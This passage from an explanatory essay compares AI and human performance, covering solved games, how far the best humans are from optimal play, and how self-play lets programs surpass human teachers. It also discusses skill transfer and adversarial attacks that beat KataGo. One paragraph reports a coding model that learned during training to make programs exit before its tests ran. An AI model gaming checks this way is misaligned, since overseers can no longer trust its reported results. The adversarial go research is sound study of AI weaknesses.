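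Recently created benchmarks make crossings look short for a similar reason. Nobody could measure progress on ARC-AGI-3 before it existed, so any crossing observed by November 2026 had to take less than a year. Designers also tend to choose tasks that current systems fail but the next few generations might manage, since a test on which every system scores zero for decades is of little use for comparing them.

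The choice of tasks can also hide cases where machines passed the human range very quickly. A reader of Alexander's essay, alexsloat, suggested that people compare themselves with machines only at tasks where either could win. Nobody holds contests between people and computers at compiling spreadsheets. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, could do about 5,000 additions a second in 1945, so it was never a mediocre competitor at arithmetic. The poker record has a different gap. Poker programs played almost entirely against professionals and other programs, so *AI Performance on Human Tasks* could not date when they reached beginner level. It could only estimate that they took 18 years, from 1997 to 2015, to go from better than average to unbeatable at one form of the game.

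The collection therefore leaves out tasks at both extremes, and an average of its figures would be a poor forecast for a task that machines have not yet mastered.

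## How far the best humans are from the best possible performance

Chess ratings show that programs play far better than the best people, but they don't measure how close anyone is to perfect play. For some tasks, mathematicians or computers have worked out the best possible performance, so researchers can measure how far people fall short of it. The shortfall ranges from zero to large, and experts have sometimes been wrong about what the best possible performance is.

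### What it means to solve a game

In a game without chance or hidden information, such as draughts or chess, every position leads to a win for one side or a draw if both sides play perfectly from there on. That result is the position's value, and solving a game means finding the value of its starting position. An ultra-weak solution gives this value but no strategy for achieving it. For example, the first player can always win the board game Hex, but nobody knows how on large boards. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the value from the start against any opponent, and a strong solution covers every position, including those that arise only after mistakes.

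Computers often find these values by working backwards. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing one or two counters can take them all and win. A player facing three must leave one or two, and so loses to a perfect opponent. A player facing four or five can leave three, and wins. The pattern continues, so the player to move loses when the number of counters is a multiple of three and wins otherwise.

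An endgame tablebase records whether each position with only a few pieces left on the board is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play. A computer builds it by working backwards from finished games. A program that looks up its moves in the table never makes a mistake in those positions.

### Draughts and Othello

Draughts has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta, which had built Chinook, started work on solving the game in 1989 and announced a weak solution in 2007. They built a table of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forward from the start of the game until every line of play they needed reached a position in the table. They could skip most of the game's positions because proving that one side can avoid losing requires only one good move for that side in each position, though every possible reply must be covered.

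Draughts ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly, so, as IEEE Spectrum (2007) explained, even a perfect human player cannot beat a perfect program. Schaeffer told Grayson (2007) that nobody alive could beat the full program, but that a person might draw by playing perfectly.

The best checkers players were already close to that standard. Grandmasters had predicted for decades that perfect play by both sides would end in a draw, and when the team compared their proof with published human analysis of the main lines, they found only unimportant errors in the analysis. Marion Tinsley lost just three games between 1950 and 1991. He may have made more losing moves than that, since a losing move leads to a loss only if the opponent sees how to exploit it, but few of his opponents ever found one.

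People did less well in unfamiliar positions. Grayson describes one that masters had considered for 97 years to be a certain win for White, until Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second. In another position, with ten pieces on the board, winning takes 279 moves, counting both players' moves, and no human player could plausibly work out the sequence.

Othello is a larger game, with about 10^28 positions and 10^58 possible games. In *Othello is Solved* (2023), Takizawa proved that it too is a draw. He used estimates from a modified version of an existing program to choose which positions with 36 empty squares mattered to the proof, then had a supercomputer solve those exactly. Human experts had again predicted the result, but they could not draw against strong opponents. In 1997 the program Logistello won all six games of a match against the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, who could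 have drawn every one with perfect play.

### Poker

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so perfect play has to include some randomness, or opponents could work out what a bet means. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes an almost perfect strategy for a two-player form of the game with fixed bet sizes. A program called Cepheus found the strategy by playing against itself. At each decision, it tracked how much better the alternatives would have done, and it gradually shifted towards those that would have improved its results most.

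Even an opponent who knew Cepheus's strategy and replied perfectly would win on average only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes.) Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because nobody could live long enough to detect such a small weakness reliably. Someone who played 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, would play about 61 million hands. Luck moves the result of a single hand by about five big blinds, so it would move the average over a lifetime by about

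5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds

A perfect opponent's advantage of 0.00099 is so small that, after a lifetime of play, the opponent would still have more than a 1-in-20 chance of being behind.

After the first announcement in 2015, anyone could play against Cepheus on a website. Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and split each one's hands into two sets. They used one set to sort the players into five groups by skill and the other to measure results, so that luck would not make the top group look better than it was. The weakest group lost 225 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the strongest lost 87. Someone who folded every hand would lose about 750, and professionals commonly hope to win 50 from a weaker player.

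These volunteers were not necessarily among the best players in the world. An earlier program, Polaris, played two close matches against professionals, losing in 2007 and winning in 2008. Its 2008 version lost only 22 thousandths per hand to Cepheus. If results against one opponent carry over to another, the best professionals were probably closer to perfect play than the website's strongest group.

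However, an opponent who set out to exploit the 2008 version of Polaris could have won 235 thousandths per hand, more than ten times what Cepheus won. A perfect strategy in this sense is one that nobody can beat, but it doesn't necessarily win as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random guarantees an even result on average, even against someone who always plays rock. A player who noticed that habit could win every time. A machine could therefore play perfectly and still earn less from weak players than a person who notices their habits.

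### Chess positions with known answers

Nobody has solved chess, but tablebases give the result of perfect play in its simpler endings. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used them to study human mistakes in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They took every position with six pieces or fewer from about 200 million online amateur games and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players, then looked up the effect of each legal move. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They excluded positions that were already lost, because no move could make the result worse, which left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

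The best guide to whether someone would blunder was the share of legal moves that were blunders. If *β* is that share, a player who picked moves at random would blunder with probability *β*. Real players did much better, and a simple formula describes them fairly well:

blunder rate = *β* / (*c* − (*c* − 1)*β*)

Here *c* measures how strongly players prefer a sound move to a blunder. It was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players, which gives these approximate rates:

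| Share of moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 38% | 8.3% |

The best chess players are nearly perfect in easy positions but make a fair number of mistakes when only one move in ten is sound. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in those positions than players rated 1200 did when three moves in ten were blunders. Among the amateurs, raising the share of possible moves that were blunders by 20 percentage points increased blunders more than losing 600 rating points did. A player with a 600-point lead is still expected to score 97%, because small differences in error rate accumulate over a game. Someone who errs on 2% of 40 independent decisions has a 45% chance of making no mistakes, compared with 8% for someone who errs on 6%.

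Anderson and colleagues studied how time affected blunders in amateur games that gave each player three minutes in total. The blunder rate rose sharply when a player had less than about ten seconds left, but having more time than that made little difference. Stronger players benefited more from extra time. Players also blundered more often on the moves they thought about longest, probably because they found those moves hard. In a few common positions, stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones, and their overall strategy does not seem to explain why.

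This method probably underestimates how far humans fall short of perfect play. It doesn't count poor moves that leave the theoretical result unchanged, such as one that allows the opponent an easy draw instead of a difficult one. It also covers only endings with few pieces, which players study from textbooks.

### Go

Nobody has solved go, but handicap games show roughly how far people are from the best programs. In these games, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Two stones are worth roughly 20 points and three about 35, on a board with 361 points.

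Before strong programs existed, professional Go players often guessed that they would need a handicap of three or four stones against a perfect player. In January 2018, the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie a two-stone handicap and beat him in 77 moves. In December 2019, Lee Sedol won one game and lost another against the South Korean program HanDol, with a two-stone handicap in each. Players now usually estimate that a top professional needs two or three stones against the strongest programs. That estimate rests on few formal games, and the programs are not perfect, so the gap between top professionals and perfect play is probably larger.

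### Short routes and noisy pictures

People do surprisingly well at the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. There are 181,440 different routes through 10 points and about 6 × 10^16 through 20. James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod reported in 1996 that untrained people, working by eye, drew routes close to the best known ones for puzzles of both sizes. On average their routes were better than 99.9% of random ones, though this is not a very demanding standard, since the best 0.1% of routes through 20 points still includes 60 trillion. But people typically come within a few per cent of the shortest length, so a machine can save very little distance on small puzzles. It can do much more on large ones. In 2006 a team led by David Applegate proved that they had the shortest route through 85,900 points.

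Vision researchers compare people with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the information in an image. Arthur Burgess and colleagues found in 1981 that people looking for simple patterns in visual noise could reach roughly 50% efficiency, meaning an ideal observer would need about half as strong a signal to do equally well. Reading is much less efficient, despite a lifetime of practice. Denis Pelli and colleagues reported in 2003 that people have to identify a word's letters separately, so they read a six-letter word in noise only half as efficiently as a three-letter word.

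People come closer to the ideal when they combine two senses. If someone's estimates of a ridge's height typically err by 3 mm by sight and 4 mm by touch, the best weighted average errs by

1 / √(1/3² + 1/4²) = 2.4 mm

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks found in 2002 that people who could both see and feel a ridge judged its height about as precisely as the best possible use of information from their eyes and fingers allows. A machine with a laser gauge could be far more accurate because it isn't limited by human senses, just as a cooled detector can catch more photons than an eye.

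### Matrix multiplication

Researchers rarely know the best possible result until someone has proved it. Matrix multiplication is an example. Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, including when they train neural networks. The ordinary method for two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. When his method is applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, doubling *n* multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, so the method needs only about *n*^2.81 operations.

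Mathematicians then spent decades trying to lower the exponent, which reached about 2.376 in 1987 and 2.371 by 2024. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that improvements since 1987 had been small and extremely difficult. The exponent cannot be less than 2, because the answer contains *n*² numbers, and many researchers expected that 2 was achievable. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), opinions on this were based on "a sense of how the world should be".

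OpenAI's models settled the question within two months. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 9/4 (2.25) on 2 October and a proof on 24 November that no method can do better. The proof shows that with any faster method, one could keep compressing certain networks that check whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than another theorem allows. A version in the proof-checking language Lean confirms the exponent.

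How far people were from the optimum depends on how one measures it. They had lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.371, which is 84% of the possible reduction. For matrices with a million rows, the remaining difference is a factor of

1,000,000^(2.371 − 2.25) ≈ 5

if one ignores the fixed overheads of each method. Those overheads matter a great deal in practice, and Maier does not expect the discovery to change practical computing.

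Once OpenAI had published the faster method, people could reconstruct it. By the end of October, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) had each given an explicit version, which OpenAI's original argument had not done. Human researchers could therefore understand a result they had failed to find for decades, and improve its presentation.

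### What sets the ceiling

AI Impacts sorts tasks by how much room for improvement they leave. Sorting them by what limits performance also shows what kind of advantage a machine could have.

| What limits performance | Example | What a better machine could gain |
|---|---|---|
| People are already perfect | Noughts and crosses | Speed and lower cost |
| Little value is left to gain | Choosing lunch from a menu | Mostly speed and lower cost |
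| Noise or chaos | Guessing coin tosses, predicting the weather | Accuracy, up to what the available information allows |
| Computation | Chess, long delivery routes | Better answers, until the search is too large for machines too |
| No known limit close to human level | Inventing new theories or materials | Possibly much better results |

A biased coin shows why nobody can beat a limit set by noise. Suppose it comes up heads 60% of the time, and nothing about earlier tosses or the coin's motion helps to predict the next one. If a guesser says "heads" with probability *p*, the chance of being right is

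0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best strategy is to guess heads on every toss, which is right 60% of the time. Even a superintelligence could not beat that average in the long run. People often do worse because they tend to match their guesses to the frequencies. Someone who guesses heads on a random 60% of tosses is right only 52% of the time. A machine using the best strategy would beat that person by eight percentage points on average, but would only tie with a person who used the same strategy.

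The ceiling can also make the best possible performance look poor. On the forecasting contest scale described earlier, where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5, the best possible forecaster of this coin would average 0.48.

The limit depends on what the guesser can observe. A machine with a fast camera might measure the coin's spin and predict how it will land, but that is a different task from guessing blind. Predictions of chaotic systems such as the weather are also limited by what can be observed. Sotala notes that long-range predictions depend on the quality of the data and the model as well as on computing time. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by less than a week. Errors in the finest details grow much faster, and meteorologists commonly put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.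 A more intelligent forecaster could build a better model but could not make up for missing measurements.

### Ties and fallible opponents

The claim that a machine would be better at every task fails wherever people already perform as well as possible, because there the machine can only match them or be faster or cheaper. But whether there is room to improve can depend on the opponent. In noughts and crosses, every first move leads to a draw between perfect players, but some give a weaker opponent more chances to go wrong. Four of the eight replies to a centre opening avoid a forced loss, while only the centre reply to a corner opening does. The corner is therefore the better opening against someone who replies at random. A machine could not improve on a careful adult's record of never losing, but it might win more games against beginners if it were better at predicting their mistakes. In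 draughts, where traps can be set many more moves ahead, it could do this even against strong players.

### Whether solved problems are typical

All these measurements may understate how far people fall short on other problems, because problems with known optima are unusual. Computers can solve a problem exactly only if it is small or has a convenient structure, and people are also more likely to come close to perfection on small problems. The route puzzles and chess endings support this objection, since people do worse on both as the difficulty grows.

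But solved games could also overstate how far people are from the best possible performance. These games have exact rules and an unambiguous score, and nothing outside the board matters. Such problems suit computers, and human brains did not evolve to solve them. People may be much closer to the best possible performance when they comfort a friend or tell a joke to a familiar audience. The listener's reactions largely determine what counts as success in these tasks, and there may be no single best answer to measure anyone against.

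The objection does little to weaken the claim that humans fall short of the best possible performance on some tasks, because chess endings and matrix multiplication are enough to show this. But it does mean that these cases cannot be used to estimate how much room for improvement is left on an average task. Expert opinion is not a reliable substitute, since experts were right about draughts and Othello but many were wrong about matrix multiplication.

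Room for improvement also does not mean that improvement will come soon. In 1987 the exponent of matrix multiplication was about 0.126 above the optimum, and by 2024 researchers had closed less than a twentieth of that gap.

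## Experiments on how machines surpass their human teachers, and where they still fail

Room for improvement on a task matters only if training can make a machine better than the people it learns from. Many AI systems begin by imitating people. A go program learns to predict experts' moves, and a language model learns to predict the next word in human writing. A common objection is that a perfect imitator can only equal the people it imitates. If experts usually blunder in a certain position, a program that predicts them perfectly will usually blunder there too, because its training treats the experts' move as the correct answer.

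Board games are a good place to test this objection because researchers can control which human games a program learns from and then measure how well it plays.

### From imitation to self-play

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10^360 possible games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* how DeepMind's AlphaGo reduced the search by learning which moves are worth considering and who is likely to win from a given position.

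DeepMind first trained a neural network to imitate human go players by predicting their moves in 30 million positions from an online server. The network was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier work.

They then improved a copy of this network through self-play, in which it played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Neither network looked ahead, so the gain came from training the copy to win instead of to match people's moves.

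Another network learned to estimate who would win from a position. At first it memorised the results of human games, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. The researchers solved this by generating 30 million positions through self-play, each from a different game.

To choose a move, AlphaGo runs many simulations, each of which follows one line of play. At each step, it picks the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus proportional to

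*P* / (1 + *N*)

where *P* is the probability that the imitation network gives the move and *N* is the number of times earlier simulations have tried it. A move with *P* = 0.6 that AlphaGo has tried 11 times gets 0.05, while an untried move with *P* = 0.1 gets 0.1. The search therefore begins with moves that people would probably play but soon gives others a chance. AlphaGo finally plays the move that its simulations chose most often.

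This program won 494 of 495 games against other go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. The network trained to imitate human moves still guided its search better than the stronger self-play network did, presumably because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrated on the single best one.

### Learning without human games

In October 2017 DeepMind presented a version that used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and the rules of go. Its single network takes a position and produces *p*, a probability for each move, and *v*, a prediction of the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Training repeats four steps:

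1. The program runs 1,600 simulations for each move, guided by the network. These produce new move probabilities, π, which usually favour stronger moves than *p* does.
2. It plays a complete game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the result, *z*.
3. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

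The quantity that training reduces is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

If the network predicted 0.8 for a player who then lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24, compared with 0.04 for a prediction of −0.8. The second term is smallest when *p* equals π. The last term discourages memorisation by keeping the weights, θ, small.

The network learns from the search, which itself relies on the network. Whenever the network improves, the search improves too, so human ability does not limit what the network can learn.

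AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing three games a day would need about 4,500 years to play that many. After this training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a larger version for 40 days and compared it with its predecessors.

| Program | Training | Elo rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
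| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then more self-play | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then AlphaGo Zero's method | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play only | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | Same network | 3,055 | |

Search was worth more than 2,100 points to the finished program. Its network alone was slightly weaker than the program that beat Fan Hui.

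To find out what human examples contributed, the researchers trained another network of the same design on human games only. It predicted professionals' moves correctly 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. But when both used search, the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to train. The self-taught network also better predicted who had won professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

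This comparison shows that self-play with search can produce a stronger player than imitation can, but not that starting from human examples is harmful. The human-trained network learned from amateur games, and from single moves instead of the results of a search. AlphaGo Master started from human games and lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero, but it also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the human games may not explain the difference.

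In a blog post quoted by Scientific American, Demis Hassabis and David Silver of DeepMind wrote that the new technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That is true of its choice of moves, but people still supplied the rules, the network's design and the learning method.

### One method for three games

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied almost the same method to chess, go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and called the result AlphaZero. It overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, but only because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games at once. The full chess training took nine hours, which would be about five years of work for one chip.

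A year later, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a fuller evaluation. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest, a score of 57% or a lead of about 50 Elo points. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, but made up for the smaller search by choosing better positions to examine.

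According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play go. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that one method can produce superhuman skill at several tasks, but weaker evidence that a single system could have superhuman skill at all of them.

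### Outplaying the teachers without self-play

A model trained only to imitate can sometimes beat every player it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) begins by proving that perfect imitation cannot achieve this if every teacher is equally likely to supply the example in any given position. The model then reproduces the mixture of the teachers' moves, so it gets their average score, which cannot exceed the best score among them.

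But a model can choose moves in different proportions from its teachers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours moves to which it assigns a high probability. At a temperature of 1, it chooses a move with a probability of 30% about 30% of the time. Near 0, it almost always chooses the most likely move.

Zhang and colleagues trained three language-model-style networks on games from the website Lichess, one on games by players rated up to 1,000, one up to 1,300 and one up to 1,500. The models saw each game as a line of text and never received the rules or a picture of the board. At a temperature near 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

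Choosing the most likely move is like holding a vote among the teachers. Suppose 101 teachers choose between two moves. In most positions, each teacher has a 60% chance of finding the better move, independently of the others. In the remaining positions, a common misconception reduces that chance to 30%.

| Positions | One player is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 60% | 98% |
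| Common misconception | 30% | Almost never |
| Four-fifths of the first kind, one-fifth of the second | 54% | 78% |

Voting removes most independent errors because different players make them in different positions. It makes shared errors more common, since a single player sometimes avoids a shared misconception but the majority almost never does. When there are more than two possible moves, the best one can win without a majority. If 30% of players find it and the others divide equally among ten bad moves, each bad move gets only 7%.

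The chess results fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature of the model trained on the weakest players raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions, as expected if the model was avoiding occasional blunders. Stronger players also varied less in their choice of moves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is like one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that this doesn't hold between players rated 1,500 and 2,000. They state that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

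They also show that a model can combine the knowledge of different specialists. For example, a doctor and a lawyer might each answer every question in their own field correctly and guess among four options in the other. On a test with equal numbers of medical and legal questions, each scores 62.5%. If a model is trained on both people's answers, the right answer to each question appears 62.5% of the time and each wrong answer 12.5%, so the model scores 100% by choosing the most common answer.

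That model beats both experts overall but only equals the doctor at medicine and the lawyer at law. This route could therefore produce a system with more kinds of expertise than any person has, which is much of what people mean by AI that is better than humans. But it gives little reason to expect the system to beat the best specialists in their own fields, except by making fewer slips.

### Rewards that a program can check

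Language models can go beyond imitation, much as AlphaGo Zero did, if a program can score their work. In mathematics, a developer can give a model a problem with a known answer and have it write several solutions. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. For code, the program checks the model's work by running tests. For a formal proof, a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step, so nobody needs to know the proof in advance.

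A common form of training scores a model's repeated attempts at a problem and adjusts the model according to how far each score is from the average. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The problems therefore have to be near the limit of what the model can already do. Self-play provides such problems automatically, because the opponent is always about as strong as the player.

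In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained in this way, without worked solutions to imitate at that stage. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero had already learned from a great deal of human writing before this training began.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mostly makes existing ones more reliable. In their experiments, models trained with checkable rewards did better on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both were allowed many attempts at each. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the 1% to 90% is very useful, but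 the model could already find the solution without it.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied the same year that longer training on more varied tasks produced models that could solve problems the original model could not, no matter how many times it tried. Whichever account is true of more of the training, AI has not proved to be limited by human knowledge in mathematics, where it solved long-standing open problems in 2026.

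Training on a checkable reward can also teach a model to cheat, so better scores are evidence of greater skill only when cheating the checker is harder than doing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the search for high rewards that led AlphaGo to moves no expert expected can also lead to solutions that satisfy "the letter of a reward definition while violating its spirit". In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a coding model that learned during training to make programs exit before all the tests had run, which counted as success by the only measure the training used.

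### Whether people can learn what the machine found

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether AlphaZero, a self-taught program, had learned chess concepts unfamiliar to people, and whether people could learn them from it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had earlier found that researchers could identify many familiar human chess concepts in the activity of the program's network, although it was not trained on human games.

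Researchers searched AlphaZero for patterns of activity that were stronger along the lines of play it chose than along those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped another program learn and it contained something missing from human games. They then turned each remaining pattern into a set of chess puzzles.

Four grandmasters, all rated above 2,600, first tried to solve some of the puzzles unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's answers and calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

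| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it. The pawn move slightly weakens the opponent's king, which later makes it worthwhile to give up the queen. Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, but giving up the most powerful piece for a long-term advantage goes against what players normally learn. The grandmaster who saw this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two afterwards.

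The experiment was small, with only 12 or 16 puzzles per player in each test, so the fourth grandmaster's improvement is a single puzzle. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the results with suitable caution as suggesting an improvement.

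Even so, the experiment indicates that some superhuman skill comes from ideas people can understand, as well as from faster calculation. Machines that have surpassed people at a task can therefore help the best people improve at it. People still would not catch up at chess, because learning a few of AlphaZero's ideas does not enable a person to examine 60,000 positions a second.

### What these successes have in common

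AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and R1-Zero all practised on tasks where attempts are easy to repeat, success is clearly defined and a program can judge the result accurately. In the board games, the rules also make perfect simulation possible. AlphaGo Zero could work out exactly what the board would look like after any sequence of moves, so what it learned from simulated positions also applied to real games.

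Many jobs meet only some of these conditions. A doctor eventually learns whether a patient recovered, but a hospital cannot give the same patient a thousand different treatments and compare the results. A system can practise negotiating against a simulated opponent, but training will reward whatever works on the simulation, including tactics that would offend a real person. People disagree about what counts as success in raising a child or choosing a research topic. A developer can have people or another model score such work, but a system trained this way learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, so the judge's mistakes limit it much as a human teacher's mistakes limit a system that imitates the teacher.

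Some of what a model learns from checkable problems is useful elsewhere. It learns to break a problem into parts, notice a contradiction and start again after a mistake, and a lawyer needs these habits as much as a mathematician does. If skills did not transfer in this way, the conditions above would be a strong argument against machines outperforming humans on every task.

Training a model on one kind of task sometimes improves it at others. In early 2025, Tian Xie and colleagues trained a small language model on about 5,000 artificial logic puzzles, and it improved at competition mathematics. Later that year, Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models trained to reason, and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not made similar gains in other areas. They then trained the same model in two ways, using only mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning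 also improved it at other kinds of task, while imitating worked solutions often made it worse at them. How far a skill carries over may therefore depend on the training method as well as the subject.

The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games during 2026 also suggests that skills carry over to new tasks. But developers may have trained their models on similar games, which would make the scores weaker evidence.

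Some evidence also counts against wide transfer. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) reports a test of language models playing out winning positions in Chinese chess against an active opponent. The models found the reference solution's first move 26.1% of the time but often failed to win from there. The suggested explanation is that they recognise familiar patterns without checking how the opponent could reply, which AlphaZero's search does at every move. Even a small chance of error on each move adds up over a long winning line, as it does for human players. Language models have also been worse at judging which research is worth doing than at solving problems that people set them.

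Skills carry over from one task to another to varying degrees. The evidence makes it unsafe to assume that people will keep their lead on every task that lacks a checker, but it is too patchy to assume that a machine that is superhuman at mathematics will soon be superhuman at negotiation.

### How weak players beat superhuman programs

Programs can have serious weaknesses even on the tasks that suit this kind of training best. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, studied KataGo, a freely available program that learned go mostly through self-play and is far stronger than any person. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary was trained only to beat KataGo, not to play well against other opponents.

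Their first adversary tricked KataGo's network into ending games too early. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo did not use search, but a simple extra rule stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the protected program. It led KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that played well above the level of the best professionals, and its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

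The adversary is a poor go player, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the move before. Looking further ahead helps KataGo only partly. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

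One of the researchers, a strong go player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a professional would be virtually certain to beat any opponent. Other people have since used the same method against several other leading go programs.

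### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions of this kind. In one test, the original adversary then lost all 50 games. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the repaired program.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others more thoroughly, training new adversaries against each defended program. The last column of the table shows how much search the defended program used.

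| Defence | Games won by a new adversary | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions that people selected | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of training adversary and defender in turn | 81% | 512 |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The first two adversaries needed only about 5% or 6% as much computing power as the programs they beat. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and easy to handle, but a program that had learned to deal with one often failed against the next. The vision transformer had the same weakness, even though its design lacks the bias toward small areas of the board found in KataGo's usual network. That bias had been one plausible explanation for the weakness.

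The defences did help. Programs learned to beat any fixed adversary with modest resources, and new attacks became harder to find. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the second defence won only 4% when the defended program examined 4,096 positions per move, though another adversary still won 42% at 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually make a go program secure.

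They suspect that self-play may be part of the cause. A program that practises only against copies of itself seldom meets positions that neither copy would create, so its mistakes in them go uncorrected. AlphaGo Zero had earlier shown a sign of uneven knowledge when it learned about ladders, a capturing sequence that beginners learn in their first lessons, surprisingly late in training.

Self-taught programs are also fragile in other games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes tests on small games, mostly forms of poker, in which an adversary could remove some of a program's available moves. An adversary that chose which moves to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Further training did not restore the programs' performance. However, these programs were not superhuman, and ordinary opponents cannot remove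 moves.

### Average play and the worst case

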